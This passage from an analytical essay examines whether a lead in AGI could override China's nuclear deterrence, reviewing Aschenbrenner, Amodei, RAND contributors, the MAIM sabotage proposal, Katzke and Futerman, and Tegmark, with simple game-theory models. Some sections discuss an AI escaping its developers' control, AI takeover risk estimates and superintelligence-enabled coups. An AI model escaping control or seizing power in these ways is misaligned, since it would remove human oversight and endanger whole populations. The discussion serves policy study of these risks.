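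The four main appeals compare as follows. By the test from the first chapter, nuclear override is absent from all of them.

| | What he or it wants | What the lead is for | Where nuclear matters come in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, July 2024 | Keep the existing lead | Setting rules and spreading benefits | The IAEA as a model |
| O'Keefe, July 2024 | Use the existing lead | Safety rules, sharing benefits, nonproliferation of risky AI | Atoms for Peace and uranium controls as comparisons |
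| The Commission, November 2024 | Race to AGI | The recommendation doesn't say | The Manhattan Project as a model |
| Wang, January 2025 | Win the "AI war" | Economic growth, better government, staying ahead of adversaries | Nowhere |

### Reasons for the silence

An article that doesn't mention submarines doesn't show what its writer believes about them, so any explanation of the omission is an interpretation. But the texts contain better evidence for some explanations than for others.

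O'Keefe probably left out the rival's arsenal because his plan doesn't need to defeat it. He explains in detail how the members would gain influence, all of it by supplying or withholding technology. Altman's article seems to rest on much the same idea. Both men expect other countries to accept rules in return for access, which they will do only if the offer is good and the product is hard to replace. Such a plan may fail if China develops good enough chips and models of its own, but not because China has nuclear weapons.

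For Wang, the audience is a more likely explanation. He was asking a new president for measures to begin in his first 100 days, and discussing second-strike capability would not have helped him get more money for data. He did discuss the subject in the March paper, though his co-authors may have written that part. Amodei made a comparable appeal in the same month as Wang. In *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (The Wall Street Journal, 2025), he and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, wrote that Trump had a chance to establish "a historic advantage for the U.S. and the free world". Amodei expressed his doubts about the nuclear deterrent a year later, in a 20,000-word essay. Both appeals were short and addressed to politicians, so they are poor evidence of everything Wang and Amodei believed.

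Caution is the hardest explanation to test. A company leader who expected AI to disarm China would have good reasons not to say so in a newspaper, since Chinese leaders might respond by building more missiles or by acting before the lead became too large. But a leader who had never considered the matter, or who thought it impossible, would probably also be silent. Aschenbrenner, who did expect it, published his view under a subheading. Treating silence as hidden agreement with him would make the premise look much more popular than anyone has shown it to be.

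The Commission's silence is more of a problem than the others'. O'Keefe and Altman say what they want the lead to achieve, and Wang's requests would be somewhat useful whether or not deterrence survives. A crash programme to reach AGI first is worth much more if a short lead brings permanent dominance than if the loser keeps its nuclear weapons and catches up two years later. Congress would need to know which outcome the Commission expected before judging how much money and risk the race justified.

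### What RAND means by a "wonder weapon"

RAND researchers have discussed decisive weapons more directly, mostly as a danger to plan for. Jim Mitre, who leads RAND's work on global and emerging risks, testified to a Senate subcommittee in March 2025. His testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre 2025), lists the "sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon" first. He based the testimony on a paper he wrote with his colleague Joel Predd.

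Mitre's example is an AI system so good at finding holes in an enemy's cyberdefences that it makes possible a "splendid first cyber strike". In Cold War strategy, a splendid first strike meant destroying all of an enemy's nuclear weapons before it could fire them. Mitre's cyber strike "completely disables a retaliatory cyberstrike", so the victim can't hack back but can still launch its missiles. He also says that such an advantage could disrupt the military balance "in key theaters", meaning particular regions, which is a much smaller claim than dominance over all rivals.

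Mitre's example doesn't include nuclear override, and he says only that AGI "might" produce even what the example describes. He was speaking to a subcommittee on cybersecurity and had an obvious reason to choose a cyber example, so the choice doesn't show that he thinks AI could never threaten nuclear forces.

Summaries can easily lose this distinction. Amadori and colleagues attribute a list of AI-enabled capabilities jointly to Mitre and Predd's paper and to Aschenbrenner. One item is advanced cyberwarfare "potentially capable of completely disabling retaliatory capabilities". Without the word "cyber" before "retaliatory", this reads as a claim about nuclear retaliation. Aschenbrenner would probably accept that claim, but it goes well beyond the example Mitre gave the Senate. A reader could conclude that RAND had endorsed Aschenbrenner's premise.

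Mitre's second problem is a reason to doubt that being first is decisive. He writes that, historically, adopting a new technology has mattered more than making the breakthrough. A country could invent an excellent submarine detector and still lose its advantage if a rival copied it and deployed it faster. Aschenbrenner's answer is the industrial explosion. Without it, a lead of a year or two in AI may be a poor predictor of who will have the better navy.

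The last of Mitre's five problems is instability. He warns that governments may act on what they believe a rival's AI can do, whether or not they are right. In a talk three months later, summarised in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), he stressed that reducing one of the problems could make another worse. For example, an American project to build a wonder weapon before China does would reduce the risk of facing such a weapon, but would also give China a reason to attack the project before it was finished.

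### RAND's contributors on speed and nuclear weapons

In September 2025, RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, published *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of five papers. The contributors disagree about whether faster progress is dangerous and about what AGI would change, so the collection, like Mitre's testimony, is not a RAND strategy.

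James Fearon, a political scientist, entirely rejects the premise of override. He argues that AGI will neither make a splendid first strike reliable against a nuclear power that has arranged its forces well nor provide a perfect defence. The attacker would have to carry out an enormously complex operation that it could never test under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its forces at random so AI has no pattern to find, add other ways of delivering warheads, or keep important computers off all networks. So even a country with huge economic and conventional military advantages could not safely invade a nuclear peer. Fearon worries more that AGI will help small groups make weapons of mass destruction and turn societies against themselves.

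Fearon's claim depends on the defender having arranged its forces well. China's forces may not meet that condition against a surprise attack, because most of its warheads are in storage. China could fix this by keeping more missiles ready to fire, which would make a disarming strike harder but an accidental launch more likely. If Fearon is right, override would remain unachievable, but belief in it could still increase the risk of an accidental launch.

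Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, focuses his paper on perception. Even if a disarming strike is impossible, a government that expects one could attack its rival's AI programme first. He suggests preventing this by making AI facilities hard to destroy, threatening retaliation, or offering reassurances such as shared technology. Threats work badly against sabotage if nobody can prove who did it.

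Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on policy, also warns that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its deterrent. But he worries most that companies and countries cut corners on safety when they compete. He also doubts that the United States could keep a long lead, because AI companies are far from able to stop skilled government hackers from stealing their models. A thief would still need computing power to run a stolen model, so export controls would offer some protection. But if theft reduced a two-year lead to a few months, most of the time the entente strategy depends on would be gone.

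Sarah Kreps, another political scientist, comes closest to recommending a race, since she thinks faster progress could make the world safer by reducing uncertainty. From 1945 to 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions, and they went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She expects a long approach to AGI to produce similar confusion, and she assumes full AGI is still 15 to 30 years away. She argues that countries would spend less time guessing if they moved quickly and could observe each other's progress, and that AGI could then help them predict how a crisis might escalate.

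Kreps favors speed, though not for the sake of superiority. She wants countries to treat AGI as shared infrastructure rather than as "a secret weapon for whoever gets there first". Her argument works only if greater clarity is reassuring. If AGI could disarm a nuclear power, a nuclear-armed rival that clearly saw it coming would know roughly how long it had to act. Transparency would remove the uncertainty but leave the motive for an attack. Her case for speed therefore fits well with Fearon's view of nuclear weapons and badly with Aschenbrenner's.

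The collection's editors also cite a July 2025 article in *Foreign Affairs* in which Mitre and Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, identify five separate AI races between the United States and China. The country that reached AGI first would not necessarily win all five. In their 2026 "Rideout" strategy, Frelinger and Mueller see an all-out race, driven by hopes of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage, as a serious risk to American security, and they draw on the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. Jackson (2026) wants the United States to win, but in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* he compares the contest to an endurance event and argues that resilience and risk management should be core parts of a competitive AI strategy.

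### Models that assume a decisive lead

Game theorists often assume a decisive lead to study how governments would behave if they expected one. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the strongest version of this assumption, in which the country that achieves AGI and keeps control of it dominates all others in every domain, and there is "no credible threat of a second strike". This is as categorical as anything in Aschenbrenner, but it is a premise of the paper's model, which offers no evidence for it.

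A simplified version of the mathematics shows how much depends on that premise. In a nuclear standoff, suppose that a first strike succeeds with probability π and wins a prize worth *V*. If it fails, the attacker suffers damage *D*. If it doesn't attack, it gains and loses nothing. Attacking pays only if

π*V* > (1 − π)*D*, or *V* > *D*(1 − π)/π

With a 90% chance of success, the prize has to be worth more than a ninth of the damage, and with a 10% chance, more than nine times the damage. So the more destructive nuclear war would be, and the more reliable the enemy's second strike, the stronger the reason to wait.

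In the AGI race, suppose instead that AGI causes a catastrophe with probability *q*, whichever country builds it. The winner gets *V* if there is no catastrophe, the loser gets *S*, and both suffer *D* if there is one. The gain from being first is then

[(1 − *q*)*V* − *qD*] − [(1 − *q*)*S* − *qD*] = (1 − *q*)(*V* − *S*)

A country that waits is just as exposed to the catastrophe as one that races, so making the catastrophe worse doesn't give countries a reason to stop racing. The paper reaches the same conclusion about its own model.

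But *S*, the loser's share, doesn't cancel out, and its value depends on the assumption about nuclear weapons. The paper sets *S* close to zero on the assumption that the leader dominates completely. A losing country with a working deterrent would give up markets and influence but keep its independence. If winning is worth 100 and losing with a deterrent is worth 70, the gain from being first falls from about 100 to 30, with both figures multiplied by the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. An expensive race, or one that risks provoking a war, might then no longer be worthwhile.

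The cancellation also requires *q* to be the same whether countries race or wait. Brundage's safety argument is a reason to doubt this. If racing leads companies to cut corners, a slower pace would make a catastrophe less likely, and the size of the damage would matter again.

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts with a model without wonder weapons, in which the United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so they end up sabotaging each other even though they would have the most economic growth if they cooperated. A harmful race can therefore arise even if nobody expects AI to defeat nuclear deterrence, and ruling out that possibility would not by itself make the two countries cooperate. Later versions of the model add wonder weapons, repeated encounters and pre-emptive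 strikes.

There is some evidence that belief in a decisive lead also changes the advice people give. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on exercises in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those procedures would normally give officials time to check whether the advantage was real.

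## Writers who take the premise seriously and reject the race

Some writers accept, at least for the sake of argument, that AI could bring overwhelming power, but still oppose racing for it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to sabotage any country that tries to dominate them with AI. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a superintelligence worth racing for would make the race too dangerous. Max Tegmark thinks that whoever built AGI first would lose control of it. AI's effect on nuclear weapons is central to the first two arguments and nearly irrelevant to Tegmark's.

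### Why a bid for dominance invites sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* warns against attempts at a "strategic monopoly", a lead in AI large enough to upend the nuclear balance. Hendrycks restated the warning with Adam Khoja, a colleague at the US-based Center for AI Safety, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025). They write that a state with sole possession of superintelligence "might even undermine nuclear deterrence altogether", which presents nuclear override as a possibility. But they also write that such a state would "likely" be able to dominate its rivals completely. This implies that override is likely, because a state couldn't completely dominate a rival that still had working missiles.

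They give little technical support for either claim. They name missile defence, drones and cyberweapons as possible "superweapons", but they think the speed at which the leader could invent and field new weapons matters more than any single one. They are more interested in what rivals would do while the rivals' own weapons still worked.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree with Amodei that AI that helps build better AI could turn a small lead into a lasting one. They call the fully autonomous version of this process an "intelligence recursion". Other nuclear powers couldn't rely on American promises to use the result peacefully. A recursion might also produce an AI that nobody controls, which would threaten even American allies.

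Rivals would therefore have strong reasons to stop a recursion, and Hendrycks and Khoja think they would also have the means. The most advanced AI requires billions of dollars of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Security at most AI companies is "remarkably lax", and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD). Each power knows that a grab for dominance would provoke its rivals into disabling its AI projects, so none of them tries. A rival might start by secretly degrading training runs, and physically attack data centres only if that failed. To make this less dangerous, the authors want governments to explain in advance which projects they would attack and how they would escalate.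 They also want governments to avoid fortifying data centres in ways that look threatening, and to develop inspections that let each side check on the other. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM would last some years, until states could move to a more stable arrangement.

Aschenbrenner wants nuclear deterrence to protect American data centres, whereas MAIM works only if those data centres stay vulnerable. MAIM also doesn't require nuclear override to be possible, because China would act on what it feared American AI might do. Even a modest chance of losing its deterrent could be reason enough. Russia might be even more dangerous, because it has little prospect of keeping up in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja think such a country might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

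### Objections to the threat of sabotage

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence effective. They conclude that MAIM fails four of them and may fail the other three. These are the main differences, with the replies that Hendrycks and Khoja gave later:

| What helps nuclear deterrence | Why AI sabotage is different | Reply |
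|---|---|---|
| A missile launch is a clear red line | AI improves gradually, so no single step obviously justifies an attack | Fully autonomous AI research is a usable red line, and vague threats can also deter |
| Everyone can see an attack coming | Developers might hide a project or spread it over many sites | Today's data centres are hard to hide, and inspections would help |
| The victim knows whom to punish | A cyberattack may be untraceable | The prospect of sabotage deters, whoever carries it out |
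| Retaliation would almost certainly work | Developers can rebuild data centres or train elsewhere | Current projects are very vulnerable, and protecting them would slow them down |

*Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, also finds that MAIM in its current form doesn't meet the conditions for stable deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to penalise anyone who crosses it.

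Hendrycks and Khoja answer that critics shouldn't judge MAIM by the standards of retaliation, because it is a form of prevention. They compare it to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. They also point out that the United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks would provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. The comparison with Iran answers the point about attribution, but it makes MAIM look less stable. A threat of nuclear retaliation succeeds if nobody ever has to carry it out, but a state that relies on prevention may have to attack again whenever its rival rebuilds.

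Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, raise a harder problem. A country loses its superintelligence programme whether it stops or suffers a successful attack, so it might as well continue and hope the attack fails.

The problem is easy to put in numbers. Suppose that superintelligence is worth *W* to the country that builds it and that sabotage succeeds with probability *s*, leaving the country with nothing. Continuing is then worth (1 − *s*)*W* on average, which is better than the zero it gets by stopping, however good the saboteurs are. But suppose that the country could give up only autonomous AI research and keep the rest of its AI industry, worth *B*. It then does better by stopping if

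*B* > (1 − *s*)*W*

With *W* at 100 and *B* at 40, sabotage has to succeed more than 60% of the time. So the threat can work, as long as a country that complies keeps something valuable. Hendrycks and Khoja want threats to focus on especially risky methods such as a recursion. They add that threats would help even against a country determined to race, because it would have to spend money and time on protection, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

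The threat of sabotage also has to be believable while the target still has nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney note that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might therefore decide against sabotage, even to save their own nuclear deterrent, because they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

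### The option of protecting the race

Someone who favours the entente strategy could use this weakness in MAIM to keep racing. Wildeford and Delaney describe how, without quite recommending it. The United States could promise massive retaliation for any sabotage, harden its AI projects and make it hard for China to tell how far they had progressed. They call this risky but say it "retains the option of decisive US victory" and isn't obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. They also object that MAIM would lock in the current balance of power and give up a chance to use AI to make the world more liberal and democratic, which is the entente's main aim.

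But better protection leaves a frightened rival fewer options short of war. Hardening would also take time, and China could watch much of the construction. If Chinese leaders expected sabotage to become impossible soon, they would have a reason to attempt it before then.

Oscar Delaney returned to the subject for IAPS, an AI policy institute, after Hendrycks and Khoja had published their reply. He acknowledges several of their points, including that a vague red line can deter. He divides MAIM into three claims, each of which assumes that the previous ones are true:

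| Claim | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% |
| China attacks, and delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%, which IAPS presents as the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months. By Delaney's own definitions, though, such a delay requires only the first two claims, so its probability is 42%. The 25% is the chance that the United States also backs down. That leaves a 17% chance that China seriously damages the American programme and the United States refuses to back down. The two countries would then be in a confrontation with their nuclear weapons intact, so supporters of a race need to account for that risk.

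His 70% estimate also concerns what China will expect, which may differ from what superintelligence could do. He doubts that an early superintelligence could neutralise a nuclear arsenal, and gives this as one reason China might not be afraid enough to attack. In that case MAIM fails, but winning the race also wouldn't bring the complete dominance that made it attractive.

Khoja thinks the September 2025 essay perhaps argues for AI deterrence better than *Superintelligence Strategy* did. It is also clearer about what MAIM is for. Wildeford and Delaney had complained that they couldn't tell whether the original paper predicted that states would sabotage one another or recommended it. In the essay, Hendrycks and Khoja predict that states will do so whatever anyone recommends, and they recommend rules to make the sabotage less likely to end in war. This answers the complaint that MAIM creates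 the danger of escalation, but it reduces that danger only if governments adopt the rules.

### How the reasons for racing become reasons not to

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also expect a race to provoke an attack. They reason from two assumptions that they think supporters of a race have to make. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, which Katzke and Futerman don't themselves claim. The other is that states are rational, understand this, and care above all about their survival.

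They explain the first assumption more carefully than most people who rely on it. For the race to make sense, military power would have to increase very suddenly, because otherwise other states could keep pace or intervene. Superintelligence would also have to remove a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation.

Katzke and Futerman attribute the assumption to both Aschenbrenner and Amodei. Aschenbrenner does make it, but it is not clear that Amodei does. Their discussion of how Amodei's essay would sound in Beijing or Moscow is stronger. A government that reads about "robust military superiority" leading to an "eternal 1991" has reason to worry, whatever Amodei meant by it.

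If the assumptions are true, a state has to survive three dangers in order to win. The first is a war before the project is finished. Its rivals would see the project as a threat to their existence, and they might hope that a limited attack on data centres and chip factories, perhaps without nuclear weapons, would stop it without starting a general war. Katzke and Futerman see three ways the United States could avoid this:

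- China doesn't understand what superintelligence would mean. But then China isn't racing, and the United States has no need to race either.
- The United States keeps its progress secret. This is unlikely, because such a project would need huge amounts of energy, equipment and staff, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.
- China thinks it has a good enough chance of winning. But then the race is very close, and nobody has time to spare for safety.

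There is a serious problem with the claim that a lead gives the United States time for safety work. A two-year lead, which Aschenbrenner and Amodei have in mind, gives China the strongest reason to attack, because China can no longer expect to catch up. A short lead might keep the peace but leaves little time for safety work. A supporter of the entente could reply that nuclear deterrence would protect the United States in the meantime. That may be true, but only if American missiles still deter Chinese leaders who think they are about to lose their own.

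The second danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage makes it worse and more likely, though they don't estimate its probability. An AI that can defeat the Chinese military can presumably defeat the American one if it escapes control. And one country's AI would probably have to improve extremely fast to overpower every other country's, which would leave researchers little time to test whether their safety methods still worked.

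The third danger is that the project succeeds and destroys the democracy it was supposed to protect. Whoever controlled the superintelligence, whether a company, a project leader or part of the national security establishment, would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country as well, and could much more easily carry out a coup. A race makes this danger worse because it encourages governments to work quickly and in secret.

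The argument is strong against someone who expects superintelligence to disarm China, but much weaker against someone who wants a lead for other reasons. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race for superintelligence from the more common American policy of preserving a general technological advantage. Altman's 2024 article and Anthropic's May 2026 paper don't rely on nuclear override, so the trap doesn't apply to them, although China may not be able to distinguish their strategy from one that does.

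### Arms control when a short lead is decisive

Katzke and Futerman model the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does but to race if the other races. They illustrate it with these payoffs, the American one first:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

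Their table, read in the usual order, has the 0 and the 2 the other way round. Holding back would then be the better choice even against a rival that races, which contradicts their explanation. The numbers here follow the explanation instead.

Let *p* be the probability that China holds back. Holding back is worth 10*p* to the United States, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one ninth, about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections that are far from perfect could still make an agreement work.

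Supporters of the entente reply that these payoffs understate the appeal of cheating. Aschenbrenner argued in his footnote on arms control that a treaty would be unstable if a country could gain a decisive lead by breaking it for a few months. If racing alone is worth 9 instead of 2, the required confidence rises to 50%, and at 9.9 it rises to 91%. Above 10, no level of confidence is enough, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Being cheated might also be much worse than 0. If it is −20 and the other payoffs stay as in the table, the United States needs to be 72% sure of China.

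A country that cheated would still risk losing control of its AI and of its own government. But if it kept the project secret, it would not risk provoking a war, the danger most directly connected with nuclear weapons. Cheating might therefore be more attractive than an open race, and good inspections would matter more than Katzke and Futerman suggest.

Another of their examples shows how inspections could change a decision. The United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of superintelligence if it built one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about national survival would therefore build superintelligence, but if inspections cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5%, it would do better to hold back. Even without inspections, it would hold back if it took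 the other two dangers seriously. For instance, a 5% chance of war and a 10% chance of a coup would raise the total risk of building superintelligence to about 23%, above the 20% risk of holding back.

Katzke and Futerman, drawing on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, note that an inspection has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying without exposing its military secrets. This is easiest if inspectors can tell the forbidden technology from its civilian uses and if the economy doesn't depend on it. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and nobody would yet rely on a system that didn't exist. They admit that more efficient algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could change this.

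Their distinction between superintelligence and civilian AI is also less clear than it seemed in 2024. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most leading AI companies plan to fully automate AI research. Superintelligence could then emerge from the same data centres that serve ordinary customers. Inspectors would have to find out what the computers were doing, which satellites can't show.

In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* (September 2026), the columnist Kluth returned to the prisoner's dilemma. Each side has to assume that the other might cheat, so it may seem safer to keep racing. Players who face the same dilemma many times can learn to cooperate, and Kluth thinks the Cold War became stable in this way. He doubts this will happen with AI, because the technology changes too quickly. If a short lead were decisive, the two sides might not face the dilemma a second time.

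### Tegmark's suicide race

In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a suicide race, in which everyone loses massively if anyone finishes. He considers the race to AGI a suicide race because people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it or give it goals compatible with human interests.

One reason he gives is that companies mostly train language models not to say harmful things, which is different from training them not to want harmful things. Another is that the first AGI will probably combine a language model with other software and tools, and research on how to control such combinations is primitive. He argues that a race makes these problems worse, because an American race virtually guarantees a Chinese one, and both countries will then cut corners on safety.

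Tegmark's argument has almost nothing to do with nuclear weapons. An uncontrolled AGI would threaten the country that built it even if all of China's missiles still worked. This makes the argument harder for supporters of the entente to avoid, because it applies to any race for AGI and not only to one meant to disarm China. But the argument depends entirely on his claim about control. If people can control AGI, the winner may well be better off than the loser.

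Tegmark also thinks that countries would hold back without a treaty. Replying to readers, he wrote that neither the US government nor the Chinese Communist Party has any interest in letting a company at home build something that could overthrow it. By contrast, Katzke and Futerman think each side needs some confidence in the other. The four ways of describing the race differ in what a government should do in each case:

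| | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race | Race |
| Chicken | Race | Hold back |
| Trust dilemma | Hold back | Race |
| Suicide race | Hold back | Hold back |

Kluth thinks the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses, may fit AI better than the prisoner's dilemma, because the worst result comes when neither side gives way. Chicken is also the most tempting game for a reckless leader, who may hope to frighten the other side into stopping.

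Supporters of the entente strategy reply that autocracies would not stop, which mostly addresses the case where China races anyway. In that case, Amodei would rather have democracies win. Tegmark answers that winning helps nobody if the winner can't control what it has built. One reader objected that a government may still prefer a large risk of losing control to near certainty that its rival will win. Whether that is reasonable depends partly on whether China really would continue.

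The other reply, that a lead provides time for safety work, is more promising because its proponents accept that control is a problem and offer a way to work on it. They and Tegmark disagree about how much time is needed. Tegmark is prepared to wait "another couple of decades", while Aschenbrenner and Amodei have mentioned about six months. If decades are needed, no lead that export controls could plausibly create would be long enough.

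By 2026, several people in the industry had moved closer to Tegmark's view of the danger. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, thinks building AI as fast and easily as possible would bring roughly a 50% chance of an AI takeover. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects the risk to stay very high even with realistic policies and thinks people should probably slow down now. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than one in ten. Altman, Musk and Amodei all called for a slowdown in the same week.

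This makes it difficult to dismiss Tegmark as an outsider, though it doesn't show that AGI is uncontrollable, and Amodei still wants to keep the American lead. When the US-China Commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024, Tegmark responded that "An AGI race is a suicide race", according to *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), a Common Dreams opinion piece hostile to Trump.

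### Tool AI as the alternative

Tegmark proposes going "full steam ahead" with tool AI, meaning AI that people can control and that helps them achieve specific goals. His examples include self-driving cars, AI for medical research and today's military AI. He thinks such tools could deliver almost everything people now hope to get from AI.

*The Hopium Wars* proposes that each country set its own safety standards for AI, as it already does for drugs and aeroplanes, and require developers to show that their products meet them. AGI could go on sale once somebody proved that it was controllable. Countries would later coordinate their standards and press the rest of the world to adopt them. For the most dangerous systems, the standards would also cover development, since an AGI might escape before it was sold.

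Tegmark wants the standards to be numerical. He notes that regulators require the chance of a nuclear reactor meltdown to be below 0.0001% a year. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% in a decade works out to over 1% a year, which is at least 10,000 times the reactor limit, and the accident would be much worse. One reader who disagreed with Tegmark about formal proofs of safety still thought a government could plausibly require developers to estimate the chance of ending the world at less than 1%.

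Other readers found Tegmark's definition of tool AI too convenient. Most people think of a tool as something that doesn't act on its own, but he includes anything controllable, so the hard question of which systems people can control remains open. A capable assistant might also help its user build an AI that isn't a tool. Tegmark replied that reasonable standards would ban unrestricted assistants of that kind and require companies to prove their systems safe.

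Enforcement is a bigger problem. A government could apply strict standards to consumer products while its military secretly worked on AGI. One reader expected that within ten years, better algorithms and hardware would let people build dangerous AI in small private data centres, and eventually on home computers. Governments would then have to monitor far more than a few giant buildings. Tegmark's argument from self-interest helps with governments that share his fear of losing control, but not with a group that thinks it has solved the control problem or doesn't care.

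Even perfect compliance with a ban on superintelligence might not protect nuclear deterrence, because a country could still use narrower AI to search for its rival's missiles. Tegmark expects that countries restricted to tool AI would remain in a state of mutual assured destruction, with no reason to try to conquer each other. But software that finds submarines in sensor data is controllable and has a specific goal, so it fits his definition of tool AI. Katzke and Futerman leave military drones and automated cyberwarfare to separate agreements.

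## How much superiority the strategy needs, and for how long

Supporters of the entente strategy expect a lead in AI to settle the contest with China. None of the main texts sets out the whole argument step by step, but it amounts to this:

1. A coalition that leads in AI gains military superiority over China.
2. That superiority leaves China, despite its nuclear weapons, with no better option than to stop competing.
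3. The result lasts, even if the lead in AI doesn't.

Few critics deny that a large enough lead in AI could win a conventional war. The argument for the entente strategy is weakest in assuming that such a lead could also make a nuclear power stop competing. The strategy also depends on a lead two to four times as long as the one the United States had in 2026.

### What could make China stop

China's leaders will stop competing only if stopping is better for them than continuing. Conventional superiority can't do much to change this, because a coalition that would lose several cities to nuclear retaliation is unlikely to attack China to make it give up AI. So the coalition needs either nuclear override or some way to influence China without force, such as withholding chips, closing markets or offering benefits that China can't get elsewhere.

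*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an essay on how a state might come to dominate all others, lists three conditions for retaliation to deter an attacker: the victim's leaders must be able and willing to order it, enough weapons must survive to carry it out, and it must hurt the attacker in a way the attacker cares about. An advantage is decisive only if it makes at least one of these conditions fail. Better tanks and fighter aircraft would not do this, but a working missile defence would make the third condition fail, as would shelters in which the attacker's population could survive.

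North Korea shows how little superiority can achieve without a usable threat. The United States has been overwhelmingly stronger than North Korea for decades and badly wanted to stop it from building a nuclear weapon, but North Korea tested one in 2006. Until then its main protection was artillery within range of Seoul, and American presidents decided that an attack wasn't worth the likely deaths. North Korea is also one of the most isolated countries in the world, so non-military pressure failed too. China could do far more damage than North Korea and would be much harder to isolate.

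The main texts rely on different things to change China's behaviour:

| Text | What would move China |
|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Nuclear override, followed by the offer of a settlement |
| O'Keefe, July 2024 | Access to chips and a share of the benefits |
| Altman, July 2024 | Access to AI for countries that follow the rules; he doesn't ask China to stop competing |
| Amodei, October 2024 | Isolation, a share of the benefits, and military superiority of an unspecified kind |
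| Amodei, January 2026 | Withheld chips, and a predominance in AI that may or may not affect China's arsenal |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Leverage from leading in AI; it expects the contest to continue |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Membership of the coalition, backed by superiority that sounds overwhelming |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Withheld chips; he asks China to slow down, not to give up |

Only Aschenbrenner clearly describes a lead that could override nuclear deterrence. Anthropic describes the non-military alternative in most detail. It expects a commanding lead to make the United States and its allies more attractive partners, which would enlarge both the market for American AI and the group of countries that sets the rules. It also expects talented researchers to keep moving to wherever the best AI is. These advantages might persuade Beijing to cooperate on trade or AI governance, but that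 would fall far short of making China stop competing.

Override would also have to take a form the coalition could use as a threat. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* distinguishes public capabilities, which still work after a rival learns about them, from covert ones, which don't. If the coalition found a flaw in China's launch network and mentioned it in negotiations, Chinese engineers would find and fix it, so the coalition could use the flaw only by attacking. A near-perfect missile defence would still work after the coalition announced it. A strategy that depends on persuading adversaries to give up needs public capabilities. Cyberattack is the method best suited to a short lead, but it usually stops working once disclosed.

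### Containing China, persuading it and dominating it

To "contain" China, the coalition has to stop it from expanding or bullying its neighbours. The coalition needs enough strength to defeat particular moves, such as an invasion of Taiwan, but China can keep its government, its missiles and its AI companies. The coalition has to maintain that strength for as long as China wants to expand. Containment of the Soviet Union lasted about four decades.

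For China to "give up competing", its leaders have to agree to stop and then keep to the agreement. They also have to trust the coalition to go on sharing the benefits once China is too far behind to object, and China's nuclear missiles would be the obvious guarantee. A Chinese government might therefore give up the AI race if it could keep its deterrent, but refuse if it expected to lose both the race and the deterrent. A coalition able to override that deterrent could find a settlement harder to reach.

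"Complete dominance" requires the coalition to override both the Chinese and the Russian arsenals, though it doesn't require China's agreement. That dominance also has to last. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* defines a decisive advantage as the ability, and the plausible political will, to stop all others from developing stronger technology while developing one's own. In practice, the coalition would have to inspect or disable laboratories in China and Russia indefinitely. An enforceable treaty might achieve the same without a war, but both governments would have to accept it.

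### Whether readers supply the premise themselves

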